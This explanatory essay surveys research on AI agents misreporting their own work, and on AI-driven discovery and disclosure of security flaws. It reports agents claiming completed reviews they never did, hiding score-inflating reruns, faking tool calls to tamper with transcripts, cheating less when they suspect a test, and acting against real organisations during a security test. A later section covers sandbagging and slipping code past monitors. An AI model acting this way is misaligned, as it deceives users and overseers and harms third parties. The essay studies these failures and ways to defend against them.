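An agent can fail at a task and still report honestly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. A wrong prediction of success is different, because evidence in the context may not contradict it. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended or whether the work is correct.

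Their test, OverclaimBench, also separates two other kinds of report on unfinished work:

| Report | What the agent had opened | What it told the user |
|---|---|---|
| Admission (Claude Opus 5) | 87 of 240 proofs | It had read 74 line by line, and 113 unread proofs in one folder were the main gap |
| Omission (GPT-5.6-terra) | 136 of 221 code files | It had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and inspected certain parts |
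| Overclaim (Claude Sonnet 5) | 1 of 240 proofs | It had read all 240 in full |

Compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the model's context, but a reader could easily assume that the agent had read all 221 files. Checking the report sentence by sentence wouldn't reveal the omission, because every sentence is true.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues wanted tasks that were long but feasible, so they gave agents five collections of files and asked for a one-page brief on each. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet a set of mathematical proofs and plan a software team's next few weeks of work. Each collection held between 100 and 519 files that counted towards the score. Every collection fitted in every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a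 model can take in at once, so those models didn't leave files unread for lack of room. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped their review and didn't pressure them to hide anything.

Each collection also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response someone had switched off. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model reviewed each collection 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

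In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs, did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report was 80.4% overall, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

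Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 both gave misleading reports on about three-quarters of their incomplete reviews, but in different ways. Fable 5 made an explicit false claim in 73.6% of these cases, while Grok-4.6 did so in 9.8% and usually did not mention the gap at all. Counting only false statements would have made Grok-4.6 look far more honest than Fable 5.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than less capable ones to disclose that a review was incomplete.

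The planted defects show what a reader loses by trusting these reports:

| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file opened | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The false claim probably doesn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. When an agent admits a gap, the user at least knows that someone still has to check it. Whether the agent read the relevant lines matters most. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others.

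### Does delegation help?

An agent given hundreds of files can divide them among subagents, helper agents that it starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
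| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Delegation made incomplete reviews much rarer, so the number of misleading reports fell by a third. But when a delegated review was incomplete, its report was more likely to be misleading about this. The increase came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models' reports were already misleading in more than 90% of such cases. A lead agent may lack information about which files its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

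### What counted as reading, and who judged

OverclaimBench leniently counts a file as opened if a tool returned even one line that appears in no other file. GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and the run still counted as complete. Only 19.3% of all runs covered every line that appears in only one file, so 67.9% underestimates how often agents read less than the whole collection.

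The measure can also be too strict, because it counts a file as unopened if an agent searches it for a dangerous command and the search returns no lines. Targeted searching can be a sensible way to write a one-page brief, and some users wouldn't consider it a gap. The 52.8% rate of explicit false claims is therefore more reliable than the 80.4% rate that includes omissions.

The model Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete runs into the three kinds. It received each agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, so it only had to interpret the report's wording. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which both count as misleading. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge with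 a fixed bias would also be consistent. The paper quotes 17 of the reports, so readers can check some of the labels themselves.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

A model can also open a file without checking it. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a model a single proof, which contained a faulty step, and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model certified the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line, a claim that a log of opened files would support.

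### Reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks don't measure how often agents misreport their own work in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its work, usually by announcing success too early.

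That figure is a share of objections, so it doesn't mean that 22.58% of sessions contained a false report. It leaves out cases where a developer believed an overclaim or fixed the problem without objecting. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of all episodes, although episodes of every kind became rarer per user message. The rise was not statistically significant within either editor or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes at the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), so the growing use of command-line agents may explain part of the trend.

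Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked more closely at what such reports get wrong. From the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had found, they selected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They sorted 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories, and a few claims belonged to more than one:

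| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on an older version |

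In many of these cases the agent had done real work. One agent, asked to repair a database that was missing tables, added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code called a routine that discarded every database command, since each one began with a comment.

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 435 work reports. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. Unfaithful claims included those that went further than the evidence, some of which may have been true. The researchers didn't count claims they couldn't settle, which may have lowered the figure. All the reports came from developers who had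 chosen to publish their logs.

Correcting a disputed report took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer. These times exclude the user's reading and testing between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about software that still didn't work.

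### Building agents and doing research

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built, extended or tuned other agents to specification. The researchers compared final reports from the building and tuning tasks with the coding agents' own records. The records contradicted 9 of 61 reports. The agents had claimed completion in all nine, and the records contradicted no report in which an agent admitted partial failure.

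Despite the low rate, the other reports could still be a poor guide to how well the new agents worked. Each coding agent could test the agent it built on only a few example cases. In 11 runs, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on these cases but averaged 9.9 on cases the coding agent had never seen. A coding agent that reported success after such a run had no records that contradicted its report.

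The problem can also appear in the agent that a system builds. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended agent, the agent reported outcomes that its own logs or saved state contradicted. One agent was supposed to produce five categories of output, but it left four of them empty in every test and declared the job complete.

A system doing research can mislead in subtler ways. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol reached 15% of that improvement after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

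Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented the methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups said nothing directly untrue about novelty, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

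### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews with a misleading report | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews with an explicit false claim | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that involved misreporting | 22.6% |
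| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the builder's records contradicted | 14.8% |

Much of the spread comes from the studies' different denominators. OverclaimBench's highest rate excludes runs in which the agent opened every file and so had no gap to hide. Including those runs lowers the rate to 54.6%, and then leaving out omissions lowers it to 35.9%. That is close to the rate Yang and colleagues found in real sessions, but probably by coincidence, because they counted any unsupported claim about the work, while OverclaimBench counted only claims about which files the agent had read.

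The method of detection also affects how many omissions and false claims are found. An automatic record of opened files shows every unread file, while a developer notices only some false claims. In AgentSWE, only evidence that the coding agent already had could contradict its report.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment, lasting a couple of days, that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. In some other runs that had looked honest, the model had described its solution with numbers that didn't match its code. peralice estimates that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as the earlier Opus 5.5. If agents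 are more honest when they suspect a test, benchmark rates understate how often they are dishonest in ordinary use.

### Why agents overclaim

One explanation is that training rewards apparent success. Suppose a grader that sees mainly the final report gives 1 point for a report of a complete review and 0.6 for an honest report of a partial one, and takes away 1 point when it catches a false claim. If it catches a share *c* of false claims, the expected reward for making one is

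(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−1) = 1 − 2*c*.

This is more than 0.6 whenever *c* is below 20%. A model trained with such a grader would learn to claim completion unless the grader caught at least 20% of the false claims.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite experiments in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators but not correspondingly more correct. The Epoch AI transcripts show models knowingly inflating a score. But neither OverclaimBench nor the studies of real sessions tested whether changing the reward changes overclaiming, and the Smyth and Tang teams both offer the explanation as a hypothesis.

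Another possibility is that the grader was accurate but the training tasks were too easy. If a model always finished its training tasks, doing the work and claiming to have done it always earned the same reward, so training couldn't teach the difference. The difference would appear only on tasks that took long, tedious work to finish. This fits the finding that simpler file collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. It also fits a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of more cheating on its hardest tasks. But rewarding apparent success would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these observations which explanation is right.

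Many false reports may be honest mistakes. The agent that pushed its change to the wrong repository had seen the push succeed, and nothing suggests that it had detected that the destination was wrong. Such errors are failures of monitoring, and better incentives to be truthful would do little to prevent them. A mistake is much less plausible when an agent opens one proof and claims to have read 240. In real sessions, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about half of the misreporting episodes.

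OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The training may have worked for impossible tasks without carrying over to feasible ones that the agent didn't finish.

### Tying each claim to the record

A more direct remedy is to require evidence for every claim. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions under which the agent tested it, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. For the reservation program, the result might look like this:

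| The agent's draft report | What the log contains | What the agent can properly report |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping bookings are no longer possible | An edit to the web form and three new tests, which passed | The web form passes three new tests for overlaps |
| All tests pass | Only the three new tests | The project's existing tests still need to be run |
| Nothing about the file import | No file from the import opened | The file import has not been examined |

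The last row requires a different method. Checking each claim in the draft would never reveal the missing import, because the draft doesn't mention it. Someone has to list everything the request covers and look for each item in the log. OverclaimBench could detect omissions because its designers had a list of the files in each collection, but a request in plain English rarely comes with such a list.

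Evidence also has to be as broad as the claim it supports. In one of the real sessions, an agent tested a plugin by itself with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user it would start normally. When the user tried it in the actual program, it hung. The log entry was genuine, but it showed only that the plugin started in the isolated test.

Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims could make their reports less useful, because an agent can avoid error by reporting almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest testing an evaluator on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it leaves out real progress. The evaluator should give the work the same score in all three cases and give the accurate report the highest score for reporting. They have not yet tested whether reports of this kind improve readers' decisions.

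### Separate auditors

Few people will compare every report with its log, so a second model can do it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and check each against the log for their four categories of error. They compared FaithDetector with the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
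|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of these and raised about 40 false alarms, while the plain request missed nearly 200 and raised about 80 false alarms. The two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the categories. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

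In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. But the file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and the command normally creates it. An auditor this strict would lead agents to run extra checks, which might be worthwhile before a deployment but wasteful for a routine edit.

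An auditor needs the full record of the work because a polished final document can hide how the agent produced it. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* described an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers. The assessment pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

The harness should also write the log to a place that the agent cannot edit. When METR investigated the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, it found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The agents had expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and had tried out ways of tampering with them. Training a model against an auditor carries a related risk, because the model may learn to write claims that the auditor fails to flag.

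### Training models to confess

An agent often has information that an outside auditor would have to reconstruct, such as which shortcut it took and why. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to disclose this information. After the model answers, it receives a system message with a request for a separate confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

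A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore earns reward for accurately admitting it, without losing any reward for its answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences with those counts, although some of the labels were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

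OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The definition suggests that this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

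In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately graded both the answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a coherent invented one. The result is encouraging because real graders also have weaknesses, but the experiments were small, and OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept.

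Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour and can reveal only what the model recognises. Almost all of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that knows it never opened the file import could confess to that, but if it has misread the rule about end times, it will sincerely report that it followed the rule.

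## Findings that help attackers as well as defenders

A report with enough detail to fix a fault usually also helps someone exploit it, which is known as the dual-use problem. Suppose the coding agent finds that the reservation program's file import never checks for overlapping bookings, and attaches a sample file that double-books a room. The owner needs the file to reproduce the fault and confirm the repair, but a competitor who gets it before the repair could double-book every room in the building.

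Making reports vaguer doesn't solve the problem. If the agent wrote only that the import has a weakness, the competitor would learn less, but the owner would have to find the fault again and would have little reason to believe it existed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) advises software teams to treat a report they can't reproduce as a candidate, not a security flaw.

A fault is also easier to exploit than to repair. An attacker needs only a way to trigger the fault and one unpatched copy of the program. A repairer has to understand the cause, change the program without breaking anything else, and get the new version to every user.

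Many of the gaps that self-diagnosis finds, such as a model's ignorance of a minor painter, are of little use to an attacker. A finding is dangerous when someone would benefit from the failure and can create the conditions for it before the flaw is fixed.

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour can help attackers. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* that attacks on agents succeeded 63.2% of the time when they used the tested agent's account of why an earlier attack had failed, compared with 57.3% when they used an outside critic's account.

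Leaked findings are one risk. Another is the fault-finding tool itself, because anyone who controls it can use it to find faults, even if every earlier finding stays secret. A test can also do damage while it runs if the agent under test can reach real systems.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented case is the use of AI to find security flaws in software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain them. KIberblick points out that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's own searches, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their software without announcing it.

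Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source work. On 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Flaws those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

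Anthropic has reported flaws much faster than maintainers have patched them. By 22 May, according to totals quoted by Openwall (2026), it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, it reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and others describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

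Anthropic has a second queue, made up of flaws it has yet to report, and says human review limits how fast it can report them. The outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on after their review. Maintainers already knew about some of these, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked the capacity to report many real ones. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

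The quality of the findings is disputed. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers won't fix.

VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It calls the repair record a staggering failure and counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick traced that number to entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The total of 629 includes every fix that a maintainer has released, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Even 629 is only 12% of the flaws reported.

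VulnCheck's figures for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are harder to dismiss. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed nine. One project can't represent all 680, and the scanning service leaves much of the checking to maintainers. But security firms may also have an easier task in confirming that a bug is real than maintainers have in deciding whether anyone could exploit it.

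Even a correct report takes work to handle. In *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026), a software packager describes having to judge how serious each problem is and whether the proposed fix is valid or will break something else, so a hurried repair can add a new fault. KIberblick, which runs a small search of its own, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It attributes this rate to checking each finding and attaching reproducible evidence before sending it. The small number of reports per project probably helped too.

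### How long a flaw stays secret

A private report protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw. Suppose there is a chance *r* that someone else independently finds it in any 30-day period. The chance that this happens within *t* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*/30</sup>.

| Chance of rediscovery in 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% |
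| 20% | 28% | 49% |

Keeping a flaw secret for three months gives the maintainer time to repair it properly, and adds little risk if rediscovery is rare. If rediscovery is common, others will find about half of all flaws within that time.

AI probably raises *r*, since people who point similar models at the same code will tend to find the same flaws. For example, VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another team, AISLE, had provided a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Several other flaws in Anthropic's ledger also had patches before Anthropic reported them.

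VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely others were to find and fix them first. It sees further evidence of this in the number of ledger entries that Anthropic has marked as duplicates, which rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. That rise is too sudden to measure how often others got there first. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the rise may mostly reflect when it labelled the duplicates, and some may be flaws that Claude found twice. Counts of published flaws are no better a guide to *r*. Epoch AI attributes part of a recent spike in these counts to easier discovery, but the counts omit flaws that their finders have kept private.

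A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. In an open-source project, a fix normally appears in the public code before it reaches users, and anyone can compare the old code with the new. Suppose a maintainer adds the missing overlap check to the reservation program's public code on 20 March and releases a new version on 3 April, and a hotel installs it on 20 April. An attacker who understands the change on the first day has a month to use the flaw against that hotel.

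Working out an attack from such a change used to take skill and time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues into working attacks, so keeping the announcement secret until a release is ready is less useful. In some projects the gap never closes, because developers fix the current code and forget to add the fix to older versions that people still run. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

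Few attacks on flaws found through Glasswing have been recorded so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The count excludes undetected attacks and flaws that are still secret. It also doesn't show whether the attackers learned of the two flaws from a published fix or found them independently.

### Safeguards and their costs

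Each of the main safeguards limits one risk at the expense of something else.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to findings | Attackers' knowledge of unrepaired flaws | Users can't protect themselves, and outsiders can't check the claims |
| Staged disclosure | The time a flaw stays secret and unrepaired | Some flaws become public before a fix exists |
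| Verifying users | Who can direct a powerful tool | Some legitimate defenders don't get access |
| Isolating tests | Damage outside the test | The test is less realistic |
| Matching reports to repair capacity | Overload and hurried fixes | Known flaws wait longer |

In staged disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately, then publishes it after a deadline. The deadline gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix and a reason not to put it off. Anthropic describes the software industry's long-standing convention as 90 days from discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days from the patch.

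Those periods are now shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. According to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic explained that the 90-day period was based on the assumption that flaws stay private for a long time and that two researchers seldom find the same one. AI has made rediscovery more likely, but it can also help write fixes. Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

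Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the rules for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Publish after 30 days |
| Any other severity | Publish after 45 days |
| Maintainer close to a fix | Up to 14 more days on request |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
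| No reply within 15 days | Bring in an outside coordinator and keep to the deadline |
| Patch released | Wait 30 days before publishing full technical details |

A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if it leads to a faster repair. Suppose a flaw takes 60 days to fix and attackers have a 5% chance of finding it in any 30-day period. Under a 90-day deadline, attackers have about a 10% chance of finding it before the fix is ready. If a 30-day deadline makes the maintainer finish in 30 days, the chance drops to 5%. But if the maintainer still needs 60 days, every attacker can read about the flaw during the 30 days before the fix is ready.

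With thousands of reported flaws waiting for a patch, the second outcome could be common. To prevent it, Anthropic's policy is to attach a suggested fix where possible and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. However, someone else can still find a flaw while it waits to be reported. Slowing the reports therefore protects maintainers but not users, unless the search also slows or more people work on repairs.

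Funding repairs avoids that trade-off. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes wider industry efforts. The support comes as credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for AI to draft and test patches, but maintainers still have to decide which to accept.

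### Who gets to use the tool

Another approach is to control access to the models that find flaws. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service receive what Mythos 5 finds but can't use the model directly, The Next Web reports. This prevents customers from using the model to attack someone. It does less to protect the findings, which are useful to an attacker whichever model produced them. Findings are harder to control when the code is open source, because a flaw in one company's copy of a program is also in everyone else's copy.

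Security professionals often have to try out an attack to learn whether a flaw is serious, and a model's ordinary safeguards may block that work. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic is letting more vetted professionals use its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Vetting depends on the applicant's identity and record, so it works poorly for a volunteer who maintains an important program alone and has no employer to vouch for them. It also can't rule out a stolen account or an approved user who turns to crime.

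Monitoring can catch some of that misuse, but companies may not want an AI provider to keep records of their unfixed flaws. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system intended to meet both needs by combining automated misuse monitoring with a promise not to retain customers' data.

Restricting one model does little to stop attackers who can get a similar one elsewhere. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, limiting access to Mythos mainly inconveniences defenders. If Mythos is ahead, the restriction gives defenders a head start until other developers catch up, but this helps only if maintainers use the time to fix flaws.

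### Keeping tests away from real systems

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge when they took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm (*Incident Report*, 2026). Constantin counts at least four disclosures of such incidents in a month, involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

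AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It is now adding finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Internet access will need a justification each time.

Some experts want to go further and physically disconnect such tests from the internet. Accenture's cybersecurity lead, Harpreet Sidhu, says this "isn't optional anymore" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). But a disconnected agent can't download tools or look things up as a real attacker would, so the test may underestimate what it can do. Testers can copy useful parts of the internet into the test environment, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

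The reservation program needs the same precaution on a smaller scale. An agent that searches for ways to double-book rooms should work on a copy with invented customers and no connection to the real email system. Otherwise a successful test could send a cancellation to a real guest.

### Can self-knowledge be dangerous?

Even without a list of anyone's flaws, an agent could become more dangerous by learning to judge its own abilities better. Barkan and colleagues warn that it could then avoid the steps in a cyberattack that are likely to fail and expose it.

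In the earlier example of 100 tasks, recalibration cut one agent's failures from 65 to 16 because it declined the least promising tasks. If the tasks were attacks, and each failure had an independent 5% chance of alerting the defenders, the agent's chance of going unnoticed would rise from 4% to 44%, though it would complete 24 attacks instead of 35.

Barkan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but estimates that it can answer 90, and aims for a score of 50 to look harmless. It answers 56 questions as well as it can and gets the rest wrong on purpose. Its estimate implies a score of about 50, but if it can't tell which questions it will get right, it scores about 34. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough that evaluators would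 probably notice, but a model with accurate self-knowledge would hit its target.

They also mention evading human oversight and acquiring resources, where a failed attempt harms the AI system or its user. They think poor self-knowledge currently limits several of these risks, but calibration could improve quickly, so developers should keep measuring it. They suggest testing whether models that try to slip harmful code past a monitor can predict which attempts would succeed.

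Yet the ability that hides an attack also prevents accidents. If the same 100 tasks were changes to live databases, recalibration would prevent 49 failed changes. Barkan and colleagues say that knowing when not to act is essential where failure has serious consequences. The AISI incident partly supports this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. If the agent had treated this as a reason to stop, it would have done no harm. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so better self-assessment wouldn't have prevented all of it.

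Keeping agents overconfident would be a poor safeguard. Ordinary users would suffer the resulting accidents, while a determined attacker could record a model's estimates and results and use them to recalibrate it without the developer's help. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, is harder to improve from outside, so it is probably more important to track than calibration.

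### How much to publish

Publishing the details of a flaw can help the people at risk protect themselves. A hotel that knows about the file import flaw can switch off the import until a fix arrives, and developers of similar programs can look for the same mistake in their own code. Publication also lets outsiders check what a company says about its tools. Schneier considers Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem, and he found its figures puzzling because so few of the flaws had patches.

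The case for secrecy is that most users can't act on the details, while attackers can. Few hotels would read the announcement, and fewer would know how to switch off the import. Early publication does more harm the faster AI can turn a description into a working attack, but secrecy offers less protection the more often attackers find flaws independently. AI appears to be strengthening the arguments against both immediate publication and long secrecy, which is a reason to favour fast repair.

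Cryptography allows a partial compromise between publishing a flaw and keeping it secret. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash or find a different text with the same hash. Anthropic's ledger contains 7,349 hashes, each for a flaw that it has reported or plans to report. At first the public sees only the hash and a date. The ledger adds a severity rating once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then check the published details against the original hash.

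A match proves that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding after posting the code, but not that the flaw was real or serious. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code first appeared.

Researchers who study attacks on AI agents face a similar choice about their methods. Kang and colleagues call such methods dual use. They report results from controlled test environments and recommend that any release of the software follow responsible disclosure.

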